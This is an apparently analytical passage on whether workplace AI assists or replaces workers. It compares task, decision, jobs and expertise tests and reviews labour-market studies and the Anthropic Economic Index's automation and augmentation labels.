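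The calculation doesn't depend on how the workers became more productive. Suppose each worker in a support centre spends ten minutes on a query. One tool suggests wording and cuts this to eight minutes. Another completely takes over the task of finding the customer's records, which used to take two of the ten minutes, and costs almost nothing to run. Most people would call the first assistance and the second automation. Either way, a worker now handles five queries in the time that four used to take, so A is 1.25 and the effect on jobs is the same. An assessor therefore can't tell from headcount alone which kind of tool the employer bought.

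The model's assumptions often fail in practice, and the most common failure is probably that the employer keeps the savings. The table shows how many of 100 jobs remain after the same 25% gain, depending on how far the price falls.

| Price elasticity of demand | Price falls 20% | Price falls 10% | Price stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 | 84 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 112 | 94 | 80 |

If the employer passes on only half the saving, the industry loses jobs even where demand is elastic. The 10% column also applies if the employer passes on everything but the machine costs half of what it saves. An internal service such as IBM's AskHR has no price, and IBM's staff are unlikely to need much more help with sick pay just because each answer costs less to produce. The last column is therefore probably the best guide to what happens to the advisers, unless the company finds them other work.

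Elasticity also changes over time. In Bessen's example of cloth, people will buy a first set of clothes at almost any price, but they buy curtains only once cloth is cheap. A price cut brings in many new uses when cloth is expensive and hardly any once people have all the cloth they want. In his very rough estimates for the United States, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. By the formula, a 25% productivity gain would have turned 100 cotton jobs into about 129 in 1810 and about 80 in 1995. An employer that passed the jobs test when it installed a system could therefore fail it years later without changing anything.

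The model also holds the wage fixed, because Bessen assumes the industry is a small part of the economy. If AI raised productivity in many industries at once, workers who lost their jobs would compete for the remaining ones and could push wages down everywhere.

It also assumes that machines take over only part of each job. Bessen found that this was nearly always true in the past. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator was the only one whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. But an occupation can remain in the statistics after most of its jobs have gone. The United States once had over 200,000 telephone switch operators, and *The Turing Transformation* describes how automatic switching almost eliminated the job. Bessen also limited his forecast to the next ten or twenty years, and AI can already do far more than the systems he was writing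 about.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for whole positions. With an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring caused more of the loss than layoffs did, so a jobs test that covered only dismissals would have missed most of it. With elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by less than one point. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case, so the task test would have had the same result despite the large differences in unemployment.

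The formula also assumes that workers use the time a tool frees to do more of the same work, which pushes the estimate the other way. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans) gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can give more attention to a difficult negotiation. The result improves, the manager's remaining work becomes more valuable, and labour income can rise even though a machine has taken over some tasks.

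Employment and pay can move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two groups of American clerks whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real hourly pay rose from about $13 to about $18. Stock and inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. A rule protecting jobs would have blocked the accounting software and allowed the inventory software, while a rule protecting expertise would have done the opposite.

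Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the computers left to the clerks. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people were qualified for the job and those who were could earn more. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because demand for the work dried up, as Bessen argues. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting the next case, but the two tests gave opposite answers under either one.

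### Does making people more capable make their skills worth less?

In a newsletter post about the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, Gans objects that their definition contains a paradox. A technology that expands people's capabilities makes expertise less scarce, which should normally make it less valuable, but the definition requires it to become more valuable. He compares this with literacy. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and universal schooling ended their advantage, but he says nobody calls schools anti-worker.

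Acemoglu and colleagues had already accepted much of this objection. They write that expertise-levelling tools usually reduce the scarcity value of the people who did the work before, so they refuse to call such tools unambiguously pro-worker. They make the same concession about the AMT Assistant. The objection helps explain why so few technologies meet the definition, but it doesn't show that the definition contradicts itself.

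Scarcity also depends on demand, which can grow faster than the number of people with the skill. The same paper gives the example of data science, a job title that dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000, so employers still pay a lot for the skill even though far more people have it. A tool like AMT Liftoff could likewise give more people a skill that employers still pay well for, as long as the space industry keeps growing.

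Gans's argument is stronger for the real products that Acemoglu and colleagues discuss. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has built a tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults and has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues call it likely to be pro-worker, although they have no data on its effect on wages and say it might increase the supply of people who can do the work. According to their own table, they should class such a tool as ambiguous.

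They are even more confident about a voice chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform built for couriers with hearing impairments, who had struggled to phone customers. These couriers had received worse customer reviews than their colleagues, but with the chatbot they outperformed them. This is obviously good, but like an expertise-levelling tool, the chatbot lets one group do what another could already do, and some of the other couriers may have lost orders. Like most people, Acemoglu and colleagues don't seem to want a rule that protects workers from every kind of competition.

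Gans also argues that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do to workers, and that economists should start by asking what the market fails to price. That is reasonable advice for a government, but a union negotiating over one system still needs questions to ask before the system arrives. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans himself suggests six questions for turning a list of exposed tasks into a forecast, including whether automation raises or lowers the threshold for entering the occupation.

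That question is narrower than the full expertise test, and an assessor can usually answer it in advance. Autor put the test in a similar way at the paper's launch, asking whether a technology makes expertise "more useful, rather than less necessary" (The Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026). Usefulness is hard to forecast, but an employer's job adverts, training programmes and pay grades show which expertise it considers necessary. A rule could forbid a system if the employer would afterwards fill the same job with less-trained people.

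This version treats schools and the Automator differently. Schooling gives the skill to more people, who can take it to any employer. The Automator gives its users instructions, and they would be no more qualified if they left. Existing workers might take a pay cut in both cases, so this narrower rule does not protect them from newly trained competitors. That is probably right, because a rule that protected them would have to forbid training.

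### Three uses, four verdicts

The table applies the four tests to three uses. Here a task means a finished result that somebody else can use, such as an answered customer question or a repaired aircraft. Under a narrower definition, the first and third uses would fail the task test too, because a machine takes over the drafting and the diagnosis.

| Use | Task test | Decision test | Jobs test | Expertise test |
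|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool suggests replies to support staff, who edit and send them | Allow | Allow | Depends on demand | Depends on who gains from it |
| A system answers routine HR questions alone | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid if advisers lose posts or hours | Probably allow |
| A tool guides uncertified workers through a technician's job | Allow | Allow if a certified technician signs off | Probably allow | Forbid |

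The support tool easily passes the task and decision tests, because a person still answers each customer and chooses what to send. The jobs test requires a forecast. People mostly contact support when something has gone wrong, so cheaper support won't bring in many more requests, and a company whose staff work 25% faster will probably need fewer of them. But if it decides to answer questions it used to ignore, it could keep everyone. The expertise test depends on whether the suggestions pass on what the best staff know. If they do, new recruits become more valuable and experienced staff lose some of their advantage. If they only save typing, the tool affects the value of expertise about as much as a word processor does.

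The HR system fails the task test, because advisers used to answer those questions. It also fails the decision test, though an employer could argue that telling somebody the sickness policy isn't a decision. A drafter who agrees could limit the test to decisions that affect someone, such as refusing leave, and the system would pass as long as it only gave information. The system fails the jobs test if the employer then leaves the advisers' posts empty, as IBM planned to do with many back-office roles.

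The expertise test gives the opposite result, for the same reason that accounting clerks' pay rose. Routine questions require little scarce expertise, so an adviser who spends all day on difficult ones has a more skilled job. This result could change over time if new advisers used to learn to handle hard questions by answering easy ones.

The maintenance tool is almost the opposite case. It passes the task test because a person still repairs the aircraft. It also passes the decision test if a certified technician approves the work, even though the person doing the repair is following the machine's instructions. Airlines might need as many workers as before or more, and they could recruit from a much larger pool, so the jobs test gives no reason to object unless the total number of workers, certified and uncertified, falls.

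The airline no longer needs people with a technician's training, and only the expertise test detects this. A technicians' union that had bargained for a guarantee against job losses would have no grounds to stop the tool, and its members could keep their posts while the airline hired new recruits at much lower pay. If the union had bargained for the expertise test instead, it could stop the tool, but uncertified workers would lose the chance to move into aircraft maintenance and earn more than they do in their present jobs.

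## Evidence on when AI complements workers

Two of the four tests require a forecast. For the tool that suggests replies, the jobs test requires predicting how many support staff the employer will still want a year later, and the expertise test requires predicting what their experience will be worth. Both predictions depend on whether the tool will complement the people who use it, and the assessor has to make them before launch, when there are no results. Economists have studied this question using old patents, experiments inside companies and payroll records. They know a fair amount about average effects but much less about how to judge a single tool in advance.

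### Eighty years of patents

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, matched US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with the occupations they were likely to affect, using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a patent as automation for an occupation if it resembled a description of the occupation's tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles within the occupation, which tend to name what the workers provide. For example, they counted a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as augmentation for the group of beauty workers that includes nail technicians.

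A 10% increase in an occupation's exposure to augmentation inventions raised its employment by about 0.36% over a decade, while a 10% increase in exposure to automation inventions lowered it by about 0.42%. Because growing occupations may attract inventors, these estimates use breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to help separate cause from effect. Only augmentation inventions led to new job titles.

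This should encourage anyone who wants to draft a rule, because the sorting uses only descriptions of the invention and the job, and an assessor could have both before a launch.

Inventions that augment an occupation and inventions that automate it tend to arrive together. Between 1980 and 2018, the correlation between an occupation's exposure to augmentation and its exposure to automation was 0.74. By these estimates, if an occupation's exposure to both doubles, augmentation adds about 2.5% to its employment over a decade and automation removes about 2.9%. The difference is well within the margin of error, so an assessor who had correctly labelled every invention still couldn't tell whether the occupation would grow.

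One patent can also be labeled as both augmenting and automating. Autor and colleagues list an invention for storing confidential information that augments computer scientists and automates the work of billing clerks, so whether it augments people depends on which workers are being considered.

The method compares occupations within the same industry, so it can show that one grew faster than another but not that total employment rose. Most occupations have links to dozens of patents in a decade, and some to thousands, so the results describe the combined effect of many inventions, not of any one product. The data also end in 2018, before employers had tools like today's. Autor and colleagues found signs that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not become more helpful. They warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

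### Giving the tool to people who already have the job

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a tool very similar to the reply-suggesting one. A large American software company gave support agents an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the researchers could use data from 5,172 agents to compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

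The assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

When a technical fault cut off the assistant's suggestions, agents who had used them still did better than they had before it arrived. They had apparently learned something they could take to another employer, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues' hypothetical Automator would leave its users no more qualified.

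The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a trial of a similar assistant in January and February 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them at random, so it couldn't have chosen its keenest staff to receive it.

Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds in a chat of just under eight minutes. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they came back with the same problem within three days as often as before. One reason the effects were small is that agents didn't have to use the suggestions. On an average day they used suggestions in about 29% of their chats, and 18% of agents never used any. Ni and colleagues estimate that when agents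 used the assistant, it cut the time to identify the problem by about 28%.

The two studies found gains for the same kinds of workers but quite different amounts of work saved, even though a buyer would have struggled to tell the two tools apart by their product descriptions.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the wider literature and found gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, with generally smaller gains when researchers observed ordinary adoption. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks. They call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four features, which are the knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context the worker needs. Novices tend to gain most on simple tasks. For complex tasks, the studies disagree about who gains.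 The review also warns that some of the gains for novices may come from workers who paste in the AI's output unchanged, which is closer to automation than to learning.

Experiments like these can show that a tool augments workers, meaning it makes them more productive at work they still do, but not that it complements labour. For the software company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, total staffing or the skills of new recruits. They point out that companies might respond by hiring more novices, or by looking for stronger AI that replaces agents. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, which left no group without it for a longer comparison.

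### How a gain for novices can cost experts

Suppose an experienced agent resolves three issues an hour and a novice resolves two. The experienced agent is worth 50% more to the employer and can ask for higher pay. If both then get a tool that raises the novice's output by 30%, to 2.6 issues an hour, but does nothing for the experienced agent, the experienced agent is worth only about 15% more than the novice. An employer that keeps paying the old premium could save money by hiring novices.

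Nobody's output falls in this example, and most people would say the tool augments its users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that technology can lower wages this way when it opens expert work to more people.

In the Alibaba trial, the fifth of agents who had the highest ratings beforehand also got worse at the job, with lower ratings and more customers coming back with the same problem. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. They suspect that the tool disrupted routines that had worked well. All of these agents were fairly new, so the trial doesn't show how the tool would affect someone with ten years' experience.

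AI assistance may also cause harm more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the software company's assistant spread the habits of the company's best agents to everyone else. Yet those agents followed its suggestions more over time, even though this made their chats slightly worse. If they stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer new solutions to train on.

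In US payroll records, the workers who have lost ground are mostly young, whereas experiments alone would lead us to expect novices to benefit from AI and experienced workers to have reason to worry.

### Fewer jobs for young people

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper first appeared in August 2025 and was revised a year later.

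They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 has fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group is therefore about 19% smaller than it would be if it had grown like the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

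The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving. Base pay has barely changed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI's effects on the US labour market may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude, relying on Anthropic's own labels for the conversations. Their most important result for a rule about augmentation is that the falls in employment are mostly in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to Claude, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly work through tasks with it, especially for experienced workers.

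This is the closest we have to direct evidence that augmenting uses of AI also complement workers, but it is not a forecast. The main results use labels that Anthropic published in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, to describe which occupations had already lost young workers. Nobody used the labels to predict which occupations would lose them. The cause could also run the other way, because a team that has stopped hiring juniors may give more of their work to Claude.

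Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't measured what AI caused. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. That could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI affects graduates because it can supply what they learned from books. The two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is wider in the ADP records than in national surveys.

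The headline number also measures something different now. The 13% fall that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 came from a regression that tried to remove changes affecting a whole firm. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that, with improved data, estimates of this kind pointed the same way but depended more on modelling choices. It leads with a simpler comparison, which puts the gap at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Comparing 13% with 19% would overstate how fast the gap has grown.

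There is still a good case that AI accounts for some of the gap. It kept widening long after US interest rates had peaked, so expensive borrowing is an unlikely explanation. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position, so the later fall isn't just the pandemic's effects wearing off. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and government records show a similar raw pattern by age and industry.

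The payroll results and the support experiments don't really contradict each other. The experiments follow people who already have the job, while the payroll records also reflect people who were never hired. If a support centre's workload stays the same and its agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, it needs 13% fewer hours of work. It can make that cut without dismissing anybody, by not replacing people who leave. It then has fewer novices, though those who stay are better at their work than novices used to be.

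The type of knowledge a job requires also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, gained through practice. New graduates mostly offer codified knowledge, which AI models can also supply.

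### Little change in Denmark

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that earnings and hours hardly differed between workers who used AI chatbots and those who didn't. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, linked the answers to official records, and compared the two groups before and after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put any effect on earnings and hours at under 1%.

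The size of the savings helps to explain this. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), users in the Danish research said that chatbots saved them about 2.8% of their working time. That is roughly one hour in Denmark's standard 37-hour week, which an employer would find difficult to turn into a pay rise or a smaller team.

The Danish work has an advantage over the American payroll study because it records which people used AI instead of inferring this from their occupation. But the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the tools have become far more capable since. The American study's ADP records run to mid-2026, and the gap they show was still growing. Denmark's labour market is also different, so both results could be right.

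Comparing users with non-users also has a weakness, because the chatbots weren't assigned at random. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, discuss this and related problems in studies that compare firms with and without AI. Firms choose whether to adopt it, researchers often measure adoption badly, and some firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI. A firm without AI may also lose customers to one that has it, in which case AI has affected both firms.

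### Call centres

In customer support, we can compare the experiments with employment across the whole occupation. The number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

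The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, but the company also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two moved together before ChatGPT. Since then, call centres there have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown in office hiring isn't the explanation.

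Of the former call-centre workers in these countries who move to other jobs, only 10.8% get into technical support, software and data work or customer success, where their median pay goes up by 7–13%. Half take another job in sales, customer service or an office, usually for less pay. An assessor who had approved a chatbot because it would free people for more skilled work would probably have been wrong about most of them.

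The Philippines, one of the largest providers of outsourced support, reports the opposite trend. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, notes that the sector is still growing even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that customer support would be "totally gone". The industry's association says that its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (2026), in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

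The figures measure different things. The association counts workers at contact-centre and business-process firms, which also do other office work, and it has an interest in presenting a healthy industry. But both trends could easily be real, because Philippine jobs can grow while the world total falls if companies move the remaining work there from richer countries.

AI may be helping companies to use workers in other countries. In the customer-support study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' English, especially that of international agents. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks that companies can trade labour across borders more easily once they can trade language more easily. It also cites earlier research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%.

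If an American retailer gave such an assistant to its agents in Manila and then closed its call centre in Ohio, every user of the tool would be more capable, and the retailer could truthfully say that it had augmented them. The tool would complement the labour of the Manila agents but substitute for that of the Ohio agents. An assessment limited to the tool's users would miss the Ohio agents, who never used it.

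Fortune also reports a less optimistic explanation, that call centres survive because of the technology's weaknesses. If so, Philippine growth will last only as long as those weaknesses do. Operators are already planning for better software. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a global call-centre company, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25–50%.

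### People and AI against either alone

Support agents usually do better with AI suggestions than without them, but employers will eventually ask how an agent using AI compares with the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together.

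People with AI clearly did better than people alone. But on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Pairs tended to do worse than the better of the two on decision tasks. They did better on creative tasks, though far fewer experiments covered these.

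People who work with AI need to know when to trust it, and often don't. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 to management consultants. On tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants worked about 12% faster and their work was 40% better. On tasks outside its abilities, their performance dropped by 19 percentage points.

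These experiments tested AI systems far weaker than today's. A task the consultants got wrong in 2023 may be easy for a current model. By 2025, AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite in the payroll study, and stronger models have come out since. If the pattern in these experiments still holds, adding a person now makes the results worse on many more tasks.

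That would be awkward for the decision test, which requires a person to make the final decision, because in some uses the requirement would reduce accuracy. A drafter should know this but might still want the requirement, because a person can be held accountable for a decision in a way that software can't.

The pattern is only an average, though. Alibaba's best agents did worse when they worked with its assistant, although they were presumably better at the job than it was and so should have gained.

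### What an assessor could check before a launch

Several features of the work were associated with gains or losses for workers in these studies. An assessor could check most of them in advance, at least roughly.

| Feature | What researchers found | Can an assessor check it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people or the AI do the task better alone | Pairs gained where people were better and lost where the AI was better | Yes, by testing both on past cases, but a new model can reverse the answer |
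| Whether the product resembles the workers' tasks or what they provide | Occupations shrank with inventions like their tasks and grew with inventions like their output | Roughly, from documents, but many products resemble both |
| Whether the work relies on codified or tacit knowledge | Young workers lost ground where it was codified, and experienced workers gained where it was tacit | Partly, from manuals and training records |
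| How common the problems are | Support agents gained most on moderately rare problems | Yes, from records of past queries |

These checks can't settle the jobs test, which also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls, and they can't be used to predict what an employer will do with the time AI saves. The business school MIT Sloan gives the example of the US patent office, which has added AI to the software that examiners use to search for earlier inventions. The office needs less of the examiners' time if they do the same searches faster, but their judgment becomes more valuable if they use the tool to analyse each application more deeply. The same software allows both uses, and the office can choose between them after buying it.

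The evidence on whether employers profit more from augmenting workers or replacing them is poor. De Neve and colleagues predict that firms that augment workers will do better, but they rely partly on a survey of what employees believe about their employers. Espinal Maya argues that two firms with the same technology can get very different results, depending on how they organise work and who has the authority to make decisions. His data come from 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in 2019 and 2020, before generative AI reached most workplaces. Firms with better management practices tended to innovate more, but he didn't compare firms that used technology to augment staff with those that used it to replace them.

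A company with a dozen similar support centres could run a much better test by giving them all the same assistant. Six centres, chosen at random, would keep their staff and answer more customers, while the other six would not replace people who left. After two years, the company could compare how the two policies had affected costs, service and pay, and share the results.

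## Measuring whether a system in use assists or replaces

Few employers will run a two-year trial. Most will install a system without one, and anyone who later asks whether it assists or replaces people will probably start with its logs. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is a public attempt to interpret such logs on a large scale, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on its labels in their payroll study. An employer could use much of the same method on its own systems, but the results would have the same weaknesses.

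### How the Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, describe the method behind the first edition. They took a million conversations from one week in December 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and left out business customers. An automated tool called Clio then had Claude itself answer questions about each conversation:

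1. Could the conversation involve an occupational task? Clio drops it if the answer is no.
2. Which task is it? The choices come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes nearly 20,000 work tasks. That list is too long for one prompt, so Claude chooses among 12 broad groups, then among narrower groups, and finally picks a single task.
3. How did the person and Claude work together? Claude picks one of five patterns.

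| Pattern | Counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A user asks Claude to format a document and takes the result |
| Feedback loop | Automation | A user pastes in a program's error messages until Claude has fixed it |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | A user and Claude improve a marketing plan together |
| Learning | Augmentation | A user asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | A user asks Claude to check a database query the user wrote |

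Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand for each kind of label. They judged 86% of the task matches acceptable and 90.7% of the pattern labels the best available. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, so they may not be typical. Even so, two people using these categories would probably agree most of the time, which is the first requirement for an operational rule.

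More seriously, the labels describe only the person using the system. If an employee asks it a question that an HR adviser used to answer, the exchange could even count as augmentation, because the employee is learning something. Augmentation can also be mislabelled as automation, as when someone asks for a complete memo and then edits it heavily outside the chat (Anthropic, 2025).

### How the shares have moved

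The first edition reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation. A later edition lists 56% and 41% for the same starting point, apparently because its total includes the 3% of conversations that fit no pattern. The table shows how the figures have changed since then on Claude.ai and in businesses' API traffic.

| Sample | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Automation through the API |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | 56% | Not covered |
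| August 2025 | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Sharply lower |

The Claude.ai figure for February 2026 comes from the trade news site PPC Land. In August 2025, automation was slightly ahead on Claude.ai, at 49%, because directive conversations, in which users hand over whole tasks, had risen from 27% to 39% of the total. By November they had fallen to 32%. Anthropic suggests that new features such as memory and file creation encouraged people to collaborate more, though it still thinks the long-term trend is towards automation.

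Part of the change may not reflect a change in behaviour. Between August and November, Anthropic switched to a newer Claude model for labelling the conversations. It says such switches usually have modest effects, but even a modest effect could account for some of a five-percentage-point shift. The mix of users also changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. An employer could avoid that problem by analysing only its own staff's accounts.

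The API figures are harder to interpret because each record contains one request and one reply, with nothing to link it to earlier exchanges. If someone revises a report with Claude over ten rounds in their company's own software, Clio treats these as ten unrelated requests, which probably makes API use look more automated than it is.

The sharp fall in API automation in February 2026 is poor evidence that businesses had started to collaborate more with AI. Augmentation rose only slightly (Anthropic, 2026), so many more requests must have fitted neither group. A likely reason is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had grown to a large share of API traffic. It splits a job into small calls, and Clio labels each one separately. A programmer might hand over an entire job, but few of the dozens of resulting calls would look like someone handing over a job.

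Measuring whole sessions would be better. Anthropic (2026) did this in its June edition and found that the typical chat producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session producing one had a single human prompt. An employer that moved its writers from chat to Claude Code would get the same kind of article with far less human involvement.

A high automation share doesn't necessarily mean that users are losing out. The June edition also linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about what AI would do to their pay and their chances of finding a new job. But the survey reached only Claude users, so it could easily have missed the colleagues who used to do the work that these users now delegate.

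### How the same data produced 78.7% augmentation

Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, analysed Anthropic's published data on 3,364 tasks and concluded that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. They call this consistent with Anthropic's original analysis, which they say found roughly four times as much augmentation as automation. The ratio in the first edition of that analysis was about 1.3 to one.

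The main reason for the difference is that Jadhav and Danve count feedback loops as augmentation, describing them as conversations in which people "iteratively refine AI outputs". Handa and colleagues instead meant mostly programmers who pass error messages back to Claude for it to fix. But Anthropic's own examples have become less clear. The June 2026 edition illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which is very hard to distinguish from task iteration.

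The table compares the two sets of figures, in percent.

| Pattern | Anthropic, first edition | Jadhav and Danve |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27.8 | 21.3 |
| Feedback loop | 14.8 | 32.5 |
| Learning | 23.3 | 29.9 |
| Task iteration and validation | 34.1 | 16.3 |
| Augmentation without feedback loops | 57.4 | 46.2 |
| Augmentation with feedback loops | 72.2 | 78.7 |

If Anthropic had counted feedback loops as augmentation, the augmentation share in its first edition would have been 72.2%, closing about 70% of the gap with Jadhav and Danve's figure. If Jadhav and Danve had counted them as automation, their augmentation share would have been 46.2%. Under Anthropic's rule, automation is therefore more common in their data than in the first edition, although their headline gives the opposite impression.

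The rest of the gap comes from a different mix of patterns, and weighting may explain some of it. Jadhav and Danve do not mention weighting by the number of conversations. If they took a simple average across tasks, a task with 15 conversations counted as much as correcting software errors, which made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. They also used data from five releases between February 2025 and March 2026, and the shares changed over that period. Anyone could test how much weighting matters, because Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) dataset appears to include both the patterns for each task and each task's share of conversations.

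### Rules that count something other than conversations

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked workers how much human involvement they wanted in their own tasks, on a scale from H1 (least) to H5 (most). An assessor could ask the staff using a running system which level they want and which they have. The answers might show, for example, that claims handlers want an equal partnership (H3) but spend their days approving what the software has already done, a mismatch that no log contains.

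Workers' wishes don't measure replacement, because a handler may be delighted to stop doing data entry while a colleague who does only data entry may lose their job.

The *Global Automation Atlas* asks whether a technology could reduce labour. It used an AI model to rate 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, in two steps. The first gives each task a level:

- Level 0 means current technology offers no credible way to shift the work away from people.
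- Level 1 means technology may help but doesn't materially reduce the labour.
- Level 2 means it could take over a nontrivial share of the work while people stay central.
- Level 3 means it could take over a large share.

Only tasks at levels 2 and 3 go on to the second step, which assigns labels such as "substitute", "augment" or "both". A tool that is merely convenient stays at level 1 and gets no label, though it could be at the top of the Stanford scale if it needed a person's constant attention.

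The *Atlas* found more tasks labelled "substitute" than "augment" in every country. But roughly 45–55% of the tasks at levels 2 and 3 could fall into either category, depending mainly on the workers' abilities and how managers organise the work. To classify those tasks, an assessor has to look at the particular employer as well as the task.

The rules are also not fully consistent. A second AI model that rated the same tasks agreed with the first on whether a task reached level 2 in only 75.1% of cases. A rating from one country may also not hold in another. In low-income economies, 43.2% of the ratings would have reached level 2 under American conditions but did not under local ones. Because the *Atlas* rates what is feasible, an employer who wanted to apply its rule to a system in use would have to time the work before and after the system was introduced.

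### One log, several answers

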